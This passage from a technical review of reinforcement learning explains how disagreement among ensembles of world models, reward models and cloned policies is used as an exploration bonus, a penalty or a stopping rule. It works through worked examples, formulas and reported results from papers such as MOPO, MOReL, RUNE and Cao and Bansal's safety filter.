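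They then removed the block's motion from the input by replacing the two earlier frames with copies of the current one. On the slippery floor, the block typically travelled 46 pixels over the three frames, so its motion should have been useful for prediction. Removing it changed the error in the predicted features by less than 3%. Replacing the earlier frames with frames from another rollout raised the error by 6% to 65% and disagreement by about a quarter. The predictors evidently used what the earlier frames showed, but hardly used the block's motion between them.

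Training had done little to make them use it. In the training data, the block moved only while the pusher touched it, so the current frame and the action nearly determined the next frame. The friction also never varied.

This explains why disagreement did not rise on the slippery floor, but not why it fell. It may have fallen because the pusher is often not touching a sliding block. Untouched blocks stayed still in the training data, so the members may have agreed closely that the block would stay where it was.

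### How far the diagnosis holds

Short training does not explain why the three predictors did not use motion. They were trained far less than the released model, but when Khan and Šiljak repeated the motion test on the released model, its error fell by 2.5% without the motion.

Other controls support the measurements. Using any two of the three members led to the same conclusions as using all three. The probe was fairly inaccurate, with a typical error of 4.8 pixels compared with a typical physical error of 7.9. But when Khan and Šiljak removed the probe's bias by comparing its reading of each predicted frame with its reading of the real one, the increase on the slippery floor went from a factor of 2.79 to a factor of 3.04.

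The released model is a single network, however, so the experiment can't show how much fully trained predictors would disagree. The alarm rates in particular could change, because they depend on the level of disagreement. The study covers only one task and one encoder, in a deterministic simulator. The classifier may have identified the slippery floor from where the block ended up rather than how it moved.

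Khan and Šiljak expect that a more diverse ensemble would not solve the problem, but they did not test one. Their argument is convincing for members that differ only in starting weights or data samples, but less so for members that use different information, since a member that used the block's motion would disagree with one that did not. Random prior functions that take in all three frames might also help, because training cancels them only for patterns found in the data. Khan and Šiljak would prefer predictors that infer properties such as friction from recent experience, as one walking robot does, but they have not tested this in a world model either.

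The motion test needs only one trained model, so it is worth running before building an ensemble. The tester removes the evidence of whatever the ensemble is supposed to warn about and checks whether the model's predictions get worse. If they don't, an ensemble is unlikely to warn about it.

Some uses of disagreement don't require it to warn of new conditions. For example, the rollout cut-off of Zymla and colleagues worked on data from one source. It took 72% fewer prediction steps than a fixed 32-step horizon and gave slightly lower error. A fixed 8-step horizon saved almost as many steps and did better than the cut-off over 32 steps, but worse over 160.

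### Measuring the error after each step

A robot can also wait for each outcome and measure how wrong its prediction was. In Khan and Šiljak's tests, this error, measured in features, rose by a factor of 2.08 on the slippery floor and 5.08 at the shove. An alarm based on it went off in 85% of rollouts at the shove, compared with 6% for an alarm based on disagreement.

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, build a safety filter on observed error. At each step, the filter records the distance between the predicted and observed states. It then assumes that the next prediction could be off by as much as a high quantile of the recorded errors, up to a fixed maximum, and judges the robot's action by the least safe state within that distance. The quantile is $1-\alpha_t$, and $\alpha_t$ adjusts after every step:

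$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{miss}_t),$$

where $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the allowance and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which makes the filter more cautious, and a step without a miss raises it by 0.01. The two effects balance when one step in five is a miss.

In one test, a simulated car entered a region where it travelled 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The ensemble score used by Seo and colleagues stayed below its threshold until the car crashed. The observed error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the region, and Cao and Bansal's filter steered the car away from the obstacle.

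The ensemble did respond in some other tests. When a real robot arm jerked a tomato out of a dustpan, an action unlike its training data, the ensemble filter prevented many failures. When the world model received delayed camera images, Cao and Bansal's filter prevented twice as many failures as the best competing filter. In a simulated task of placing a globe on a shelf, the ensemble filter had the fewest failures under altered timing and delayed images, but it intervened so often that the robot frequently stalled. These results fit Khan and Šiljak's account, in which disagreement responds to unusual inputs whether or not the predictions are wrong.

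A planner compares many imagined action sequences before the robot moves, so it has no observed error for any of them. Past errors can make the robot more cautious in general, but Cao and Bansal's filter allows for the same error whichever action the robot considers, so it can't identify which plan leads onto ice. Observed error also can't prevent an irreversible first mistake, and Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method is reactive. Because observed error includes any randomness in the outcome, harmless noise can make the filter more cautious. A robot could still use disagreement to compare short plans in familiar conditions and observed error to detect that conditions have changed.

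*Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) proposes another signal that needs no extra ensemble members, based on inconsistency between a learned model and a value function. Consistency between learned parts can also mislead. In the car test, a filter that compared its value function with the function's own training target did not respond for several steps after the car sped up, because the value function had learned from the same mistaken world model.

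## The three uses compared on the same terms

An exploring agent adds disagreement to its reward, while an imitator or a policy trained on a reward model subtracts it. Applying each rule to the same scores shows where the rules differ and which mistake most of them share.

### One example under every rule

Suppose five reward models score three options. Option C's true value is 0.1, but all five models overrate it because they share the same fault.

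| Option | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.2, 1.4, 0.9, 1.2, 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.228 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The next table applies each rule to these scores. The clipped rule is DRIL's, which normally uses cloned policies instead of reward models.

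| Rule | A | B | C | A or B? | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | B | C |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.90 | A | C |
| Mean − variance | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.90 | A | C |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.90 | B | C |
| +1 if variance is at most 0.01, otherwise −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | A | A or C |
| Mean + 0.05 × standard deviation | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.90 | B | C |
| Mean + standard deviation | 0.66 | 1.28 | 0.90 | B | B |
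| Variance alone | 0.004 | 0.228 | 0 | B | B |

B has a higher mean than A, but A scores slightly higher on the mean minus the variance. A scores higher only when the variance has a weight above 0.89. At 0.5, the weight that worked best in the best-of-$n$ tests of Coste and colleagues, B still scores higher.

Once C is available, the agent picks it under the mean, the minimum and both variance penalties. The clipped rule doesn't use the mean, so A and C tie. Only a large bonus for disagreement leads the agent away from C, because the ensemble members disagree about B, not because of any problem with C.

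A variance penalty can make C more common. Suppose a policy initially produces the three options equally often, and training maximises the reward with a KL penalty of weight 0.1. With the mean as the reward, the optimal policy produces C 71% of the time. Subtracting the variance raises this to 92%, because it lowers the score of C's main competitor and leaves C's score unchanged. With a KL weight of 1, the optimal policy produces C 38% of the time with the mean alone and 41% with the variance subtracted. The KL penalty limits how common C becomes because it doesn't depend on the members' scores.

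### What happens after the choice

When an exploring agent picks B, it observes the result, and all five models train on it. If B is worth 0.3, the scores move towards 0.3, the disagreement shrinks, and the agent stops picking B. If that takes ten trials, the agent has earned 3 points less than it would have by choosing A each time.

A policy trained against a fixed ensemble picks C and gets 0.1, where A would have given 0.6. The policy's actions don't change the ensemble's scores, so over 1,000 uses it loses 500 points. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) describes the same asymmetry for dynamics models. When an agent can act in the environment, a model's errors in unfamiliar states often lead the agent to explore those states, and the new data corrects the errors. When the agent has only recorded data, the errors remain.

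A false alarm is also permanent when the ensemble is fixed. If B is really worth 1.2, a penalised policy that settles on A is never corrected. But more optimisation makes false agreement more harmful, because training searches for options like C and not for missed opportunities like B. If one response in 1,000 has a fault that leads all members to overrate it, a sample of 16 responses contains one 1.6% of the time, and a sample of 1,000 contains one 63% of the time.

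In principle, a larger set of models could reveal the problem with C. *MOReL*, a method that stops imagined rollouts where dynamics models disagree, normally compares a few trained networks. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) analyses a version that uses the largest disagreement between any two models consistent with the data. If one such model scored C at 0.1, the gap of 0.8 would reveal the problem, but five trained networks may not include that model. Even the version with the larger set fails if no model in the class can represent the truth.

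### Exceptions to the asymmetry

The asymmetry depends on whether the ensemble receives new data, not on the sign of the disagreement term. If people keep labelling what a policy produces, a policy that exploits C soon reveals the error. Using the ensemble's mean or minimum as the reward then corrects the error faster than rewarding variance alone, which never leads the agent to try C.

How the system chooses what to label also matters. Suppose people compare pairs of options, and a program selects the pairs on which the five ensemble members disagree. Three members prefer B to A and two prefer A to B, so the program is likely to ask about that pair. All five prefer C to A, so it probably won't ask about that pair. It may ask about B and C, and the answer could show that C is worse, but the models could fit that answer by raising their scores for B instead of lowering their scores for C.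 Asking about some pairs at random would guard against this. Haridas and colleagues' driving policy had a similar problem when it received labels only where its predictions disagreed.

Fresh data don't correct every kind of false agreement. Suppose all members score an option D at 0.1 although it is worth 0.9. D has a low mean and no disagreement, so no rule in the table would choose it over A, and an exploring agent could miss it indefinitely. Occasional random actions, or a bonus that doesn't depend on the ensemble, give the agent some chance of finding it.

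Besides wasting time, false alarms can lead a robot to break something while investigating an uncertain action. An agent that can trigger endless new images may also never resolve the disagreement they cause.

Subtracting disagreement can help even when new data keep arriving. Soffair and Katz (2026), in *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, apply a penalty to value functions, which learn partly from their own estimates of future reward. An estimate that is too high can spread to earlier states before new experience corrects it. Their training target is

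$$y = r + \gamma\,(Q_{\min} - \alpha\,\sigma_Q),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $Q_{\min}$ is the lowest estimate for the next step, $\sigma_Q$ is the standard deviation of the estimates, and $\alpha$ is the penalty weight. If two value functions estimate 10 and 14, the minimum is 10, and a weight of 0.2 lowers it to 9.6.

On six simulated robot tasks where the agent kept collecting data, that weight improved two standard algorithms by an average of 18.5% and 18.8%. It was the best of four weights tested, and the scores come from the best point in each run, so the gain may be smaller in ordinary use. Still, the result shows that a bonus is not always the better choice when the agent can collect fresh data. The choice between a bonus and a penalty also depends on whether the main problem is missing experience or overestimated value.

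### Adding disagreement among reward models

Most reward-model ensembles use disagreement as a penalty. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, use it as a bonus. Their method, RUNE, trains a simulated robot on comparisons between short clips of its behaviour:

1. The robot acts, and the program stores its experience.
2. At intervals, a teacher compares pairs of clips from that experience. The program selects pairs by disagreement.
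3. Three reward models train on the comparisons.
4. The program recalculates the rewards for all stored experience, and the policy trains on them.

The reward is

$$r_t = \text{mean}_t + \beta_t \times \text{standard deviation}_t, \qquad \beta_t = 0.05\,(1-\rho)^t,$$

where $\rho$ sets how quickly the bonus fades. This is the opposite of a disagreement penalty on the same kind of ensemble. The difference makes sense because RUNE's teacher can label the unfamiliar behaviour that the bonus encourages. With a fixed set of comparisons, the same bonus would favour responses that one faulty member overrates.

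Liang and colleagues tested RUNE on robot-arm tasks with a scripted teacher that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. The table shows final success rates over five runs for the smaller of two label budgets:

| Task | Comparisons | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 5,000 | 94% | 99% |
| Sweep Into | 5,000 | 80% | 90% |
| Door Unlock | 2,500 | 64% | 80% |
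| Door Open | 2,000 | 90% | 100% |
| Door Close | 500 | 80% | 100% |
| Window Close | 500 | 86% | 99% |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 35% | 51% |

RUNE consistently improves results, but the size of the gains is uncertain. On Door Close, for example, the whole difference could come from one failed run out of five. RUNE also learned faster than versions that used prediction error, the variety of visited states, or disagreement among five dynamics models as the bonus. One likely reason is that disagreement among reward models directs the robot towards behaviour whose value is unclear, while disagreement among dynamics models also rewards irrelevant novelty. RUNE needs no additional networks because it reuses the three existing reward models.

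RUNE limits each member's score to between −1 and 1, so the standard deviation can't exceed 1 and, with a bonus weight of 0.05, the bonus can't exceed 0.05. At that weight, C still wins in the example with options A, B and C, and B wins only if the weight is above 0.21. RUNE therefore mainly changes choices between options with similar mean scores.

The scripted teacher also has no systematic bias. With biased human judgements, more comparisons would teach all three members the same fault.

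RUNE's bonus fades with training steps, regardless of how much of the label budget remains. At the slowest decay rate tested, $\rho = 0.00001$, the bonus weight takes about 69,000 steps to halve, so some bonus can remain after the last comparison. The reward models are fixed from then on, and a penalty may be more appropriate. Liang and colleagues let the weight approach zero but did not test negative values.

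### Subtracting disagreement among dynamics models

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from recorded experience without letting it act in the environment. The recordings include rewards and can come from any policies, not only an expert. An agent can learn a dynamics model from them and train its policy in simulation, but the policy may reach simulated states where the model's errors lead to high rewards.

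*Nothing to Disagree About* contrasts two responses to this problem, MOPO and MOReL, with Plan2Explore's opposite use of uncertainty. MOPO lowers the imagined reward to

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u$ estimates the model's error. Yu and colleagues prove that if $u$ is never below the true error, and $\lambda$ is large enough to turn model error into lost reward, a policy's penalised return in the model can't exceed its real return. The policy $\hat\pi$ that maximises the penalised return then satisfies

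$$\text{return}(\hat\pi) \ge \max_\pi\left[\text{return}(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\right],$$

where $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the total discounted uncertainty along the imagined path of policy $\pi$. The factor of 2 appears because the penalty lowers the return of $\pi$ once, and the model may already have underestimated it by as much again.

Suppose the policy that produced the data has a return of 100 and a total penalty of 5, while another has a return of 150 and a total penalty of 20. Subtracting twice the penalty from each return gives guarantees of 90 and 110, so MOPO's policy is guaranteed a return of at least 110. The agent can therefore leave the recorded behaviour when the expected gain is large enough.

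When ensemble members agree on a wrong prediction, the proof no longer applies, because their disagreement is not an upper bound on the error. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their practical estimate also lacks this guarantee.

MOPO's uncertainty estimate is the largest standard deviation that any ensemble member predicts for the next state. This is different from disagreement between members, although *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MOPO-style penalties that way. The estimate is meant to include randomness in the environment as well as uncertainty from limited data. Including both would make it a poor exploration reward, but as a penalty it only makes the policy avoid some harmless randomness, which is usually a smaller problem.

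Yu and colleagues also tested a disagreement penalty, using the largest distance between one member's prediction and the average. The first two tasks below use mixed-quality data for the same task. The other two require a simulated cheetah to jump and a four-legged robot to run at an angle, with data from robots trained to run forwards:

| Penalty | Cheetah running | Two-legged walking | Cheetah jumping | Running at an angle |
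|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 6,406 | 1,916 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Disagreement | 6,449 | 1,924 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| True model error | 6,984 | – | 3,819 | – |
| None | 6,409 | 1,421 | −981 | 19 |

For cheetah running, neither penalty changed the average score much. When the new task required the robot to depart from familiar behaviour, it succeeded with either penalty and failed without one. On those tasks, the disagreement penalty did somewhat worse than the one based on predicted standard deviation.

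A penalty cannot replace missing data. At an angle of 30 degrees, MOPO scored 2,531, above the best recorded run's 2,312. It scored below the best recorded run at 60 degrees (841 against 1,954) and at 90 degrees (−503 against 839). An exploring agent could practise turning and improve its models, but MOPO can use only its existing recordings.

### Stopping where dynamics models disagree

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use a stricter rule. They train four dynamics models with different starting weights and orders of training examples, then compute the largest distance between any two predictions:

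$$\text{disc}(s,a) = \max_{i,j}\,\lVert f_i(s,a) - f_j(s,a)\rVert.$$

If this distance exceeds a threshold, the imagined rollout moves to a state called HALT, where it stays and receives a large negative reward at every step. The policy then trains in this modified model.

The two rules treat a short risky passage differently. Suppose an agent can earn 1 point per step for 20 steps in a familiar area, or spend two steps crossing an unfamiliar area at 1 point each and then earn 2 points per step for the remaining 18. If the uncertainty during the crossing is 3 and $\lambda = 1$, the crossing route is worth $2(1-3) + 18 \times 2 = 32$ points under MOPO, so the agent takes it over the 20 points for staying. Under MOReL, the route ends at the first uncertain step, so the reward on the other side doesn't count. Which rule is better depends on whether the models' predictions about the other side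 are correct.

Kidambi and colleagues point out that MOReL, like R-MAX and other earlier exploration algorithms, divides the world into known and unknown parts. R-MAX assumes the highest possible reward in the unknown part, which sends the agent there to collect data that can turn unknown states into known ones. The theoretical version of MOReL, which cannot collect new data, assumes the lowest possible reward there, which keeps the agent away.

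Without the HALT state, training inside the learned model worked well at first, but after a few hundred policy updates, performance dropped on three of four simulated robots. MOReL's training remained stable, but its scores depended heavily on what the data covered. It scored 3,642 on the one-legged Hopper and 3,663 on the four-legged Ant with data from a partly trained policy, compared with 2,354 and 1,001 with the same amount of data from a random policy.

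On 12 standard datasets, MOReL averaged 64.4 and MOPO averaged 36.6, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. MOPO did better on all four datasets for the simulated cheetah and worse on the other eight. The methods also differ in how they train models and policies, so these scores don't show that stopping is generally better than subtracting a penalty.

### Both signs in one agent

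An agent can use disagreement as a reward for collecting data and as a reason to distrust imagined data. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, do this in an agent based on DreamerV3, a newer version of Dreamer. Five small networks predict the features of the next observation. The variance of their predictions has two uses:

1. The agent adds it to the task reward, so the policy seeks states the model has not learned well.
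2. The program compares it with the usual variance at the same depth in imagined rollouts. It flags a step if the variance is more than two standard deviations above the running average, and discards the rollout if at least a quarter of its steps are flagged.

The bonus rewards uncertainty and the filter limits it, but the thresholds allow both to be used together. The filter excludes a rollout only if it stays unusually uncertain for many steps, so a rollout that briefly enters unfamiliar states keeps its bonus and trains the policy. The filter applies only to imagined experience, so the world model still trains on everything the agent observes.

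Uncertainty normally grows with depth, so a single threshold would penalise late steps even in ordinary rollouts. In a driving test, Liu and colleagues found that using a separate average for each depth worked better than pooling all depths.

After 100,000 training steps on a simulated highway, the agent scored 476, compared with 375 for DreamerV3, and drove 502 metres instead of 391. But its crash intensity was higher, at 3,064 compared with 2,449. The agent outscored DreamerV3 with only the exploration bonus or only the filter, and scored highest with both. It also averaged 608 on six control tasks, compared with 457 for DreamerV3. Liu and colleagues chose tasks where DreamerV3 had difficulty learning from images, so this average may overstate the general benefit.

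The filter has two weaknesses. Its threshold is relative, so if the world model becomes less reliable everywhere, the running average rises and the filter may discard no more rollouts than before. It also keeps rollouts on which the networks make similar wrong predictions. This could matter in practice because Berger and colleagues found that disagreement in recurrent world models can stay low while errors grow.

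### Exploring around a cloned policy

Disagreement can also control where an agent explores without changing its reward. Residual reinforcement learning trains a second policy to add corrections to an existing policy's actions. If the second policy makes corrections in every state from the start, its early mistakes can ruin behaviour that already works.

Dodeja, Schmeckpeper and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning With Uncertainty Estimation*, apply corrections only where the cloned base policy is uncertain:

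$$a = \begin{cases} a_{\text{base}} & \text{if uncertainty} < \tau, \\ a_{\text{base}} + a_{\text{correction}} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad \tau = U e^{-t/\text{decay}}.$$

The method measures uncertainty either by the variance of an ensemble of cloned policies or by the distance to the nearest demonstrated state. The threshold $\tau$ starts at $U$ and falls towards zero over $t$ steps, so the agent can eventually correct any action. Unlike DRIL, the method needs a task reward to determine which corrections help.

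The threshold falls so that the agent can correct a wrong action on which the cloned policies agree. A constant threshold would never allow that correction. In Dodeja and colleagues' tests, a constant threshold kept performance close to that of the base policy. Letting the threshold fall to zero gave the most stable improvement, while stopping at a fixed minimum gave a lower final success rate.

The most confident mistakes still take the longest to correct. With a decay constant of 400,000 steps, which is within the range that worked well, a state whose uncertainty is 1% of $U$ can be corrected only after about 1.8 million steps. A faster decay allows correction sooner, but Dodeja and colleagues found that decaying too fast caused drops in performance that were hard to recover from.

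The method beat or matched the alternatives on simulated robot-arm tasks that rewarded the agent only for success. When the robot had to move a can using camera images, the success rate of ordinary residual learning fell to zero early in training, then recovered. A version that improved an ensemble of policies and used their disagreement to limit corrections started well and avoided the drop.

On two kitchen datasets that included undirected behaviour, distance from the data did not improve on the base policy. The demonstrations covered many states without showing useful actions there, so being close to the data did not mean that the policy was right. Ensemble variance worked better on these datasets, probably because the cloned policies copied different actions where the demonstrations were inconsistent.

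### Choosing how to use disagreement

The choice depends first on whether the ensemble will receive new data from the states the policy visits. If it will, and exploration is safe, a disagreement bonus can help the agent find what its models have not learned. If it won't, a penalty or a stopping rule is safer, but either one needs a second safeguard for cases where the models agree and are wrong.

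| Use | Ensemble | Role of disagreement | Fresh data for the ensemble? | Costly error | What to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring an environment | Dynamics models | Bonus | Yes | Lasting disagreement about noise | A noise correction if the agent can trigger randomness |
| Learning from ongoing human comparisons | Reward models | Small, fading bonus | Yes, until labels run out | A bonus that outlasts the labels | A schedule tied to the label budget, and some random comparisons |
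| Imitating fixed demonstrations | Cloned policies | Penalty | No | Agreement on a wrong action | A cloning term and early stopping |
| Optimising a fixed learned reward | Reward models | Penalty | No | A fault that all members share | A KL penalty and fresh human checks |
| Learning from recorded experience | Dynamics models | Penalty or stopping rule | No | High imagined reward where the models wrongly agree | Short rollouts that start from recorded states |
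| Training in a world model while exploring | Next-step predictors | Bonus, and a filter on imagined rollouts | Yes | Confident but wrong imagined rollouts | Thresholds for each depth, and checks against real outcomes |
| Improving a cloned policy with a task reward | Cloned policies | Limit on where to explore | No, but the corrections keep learning | Confident mistakes that remain protected | A threshold that falls to zero |
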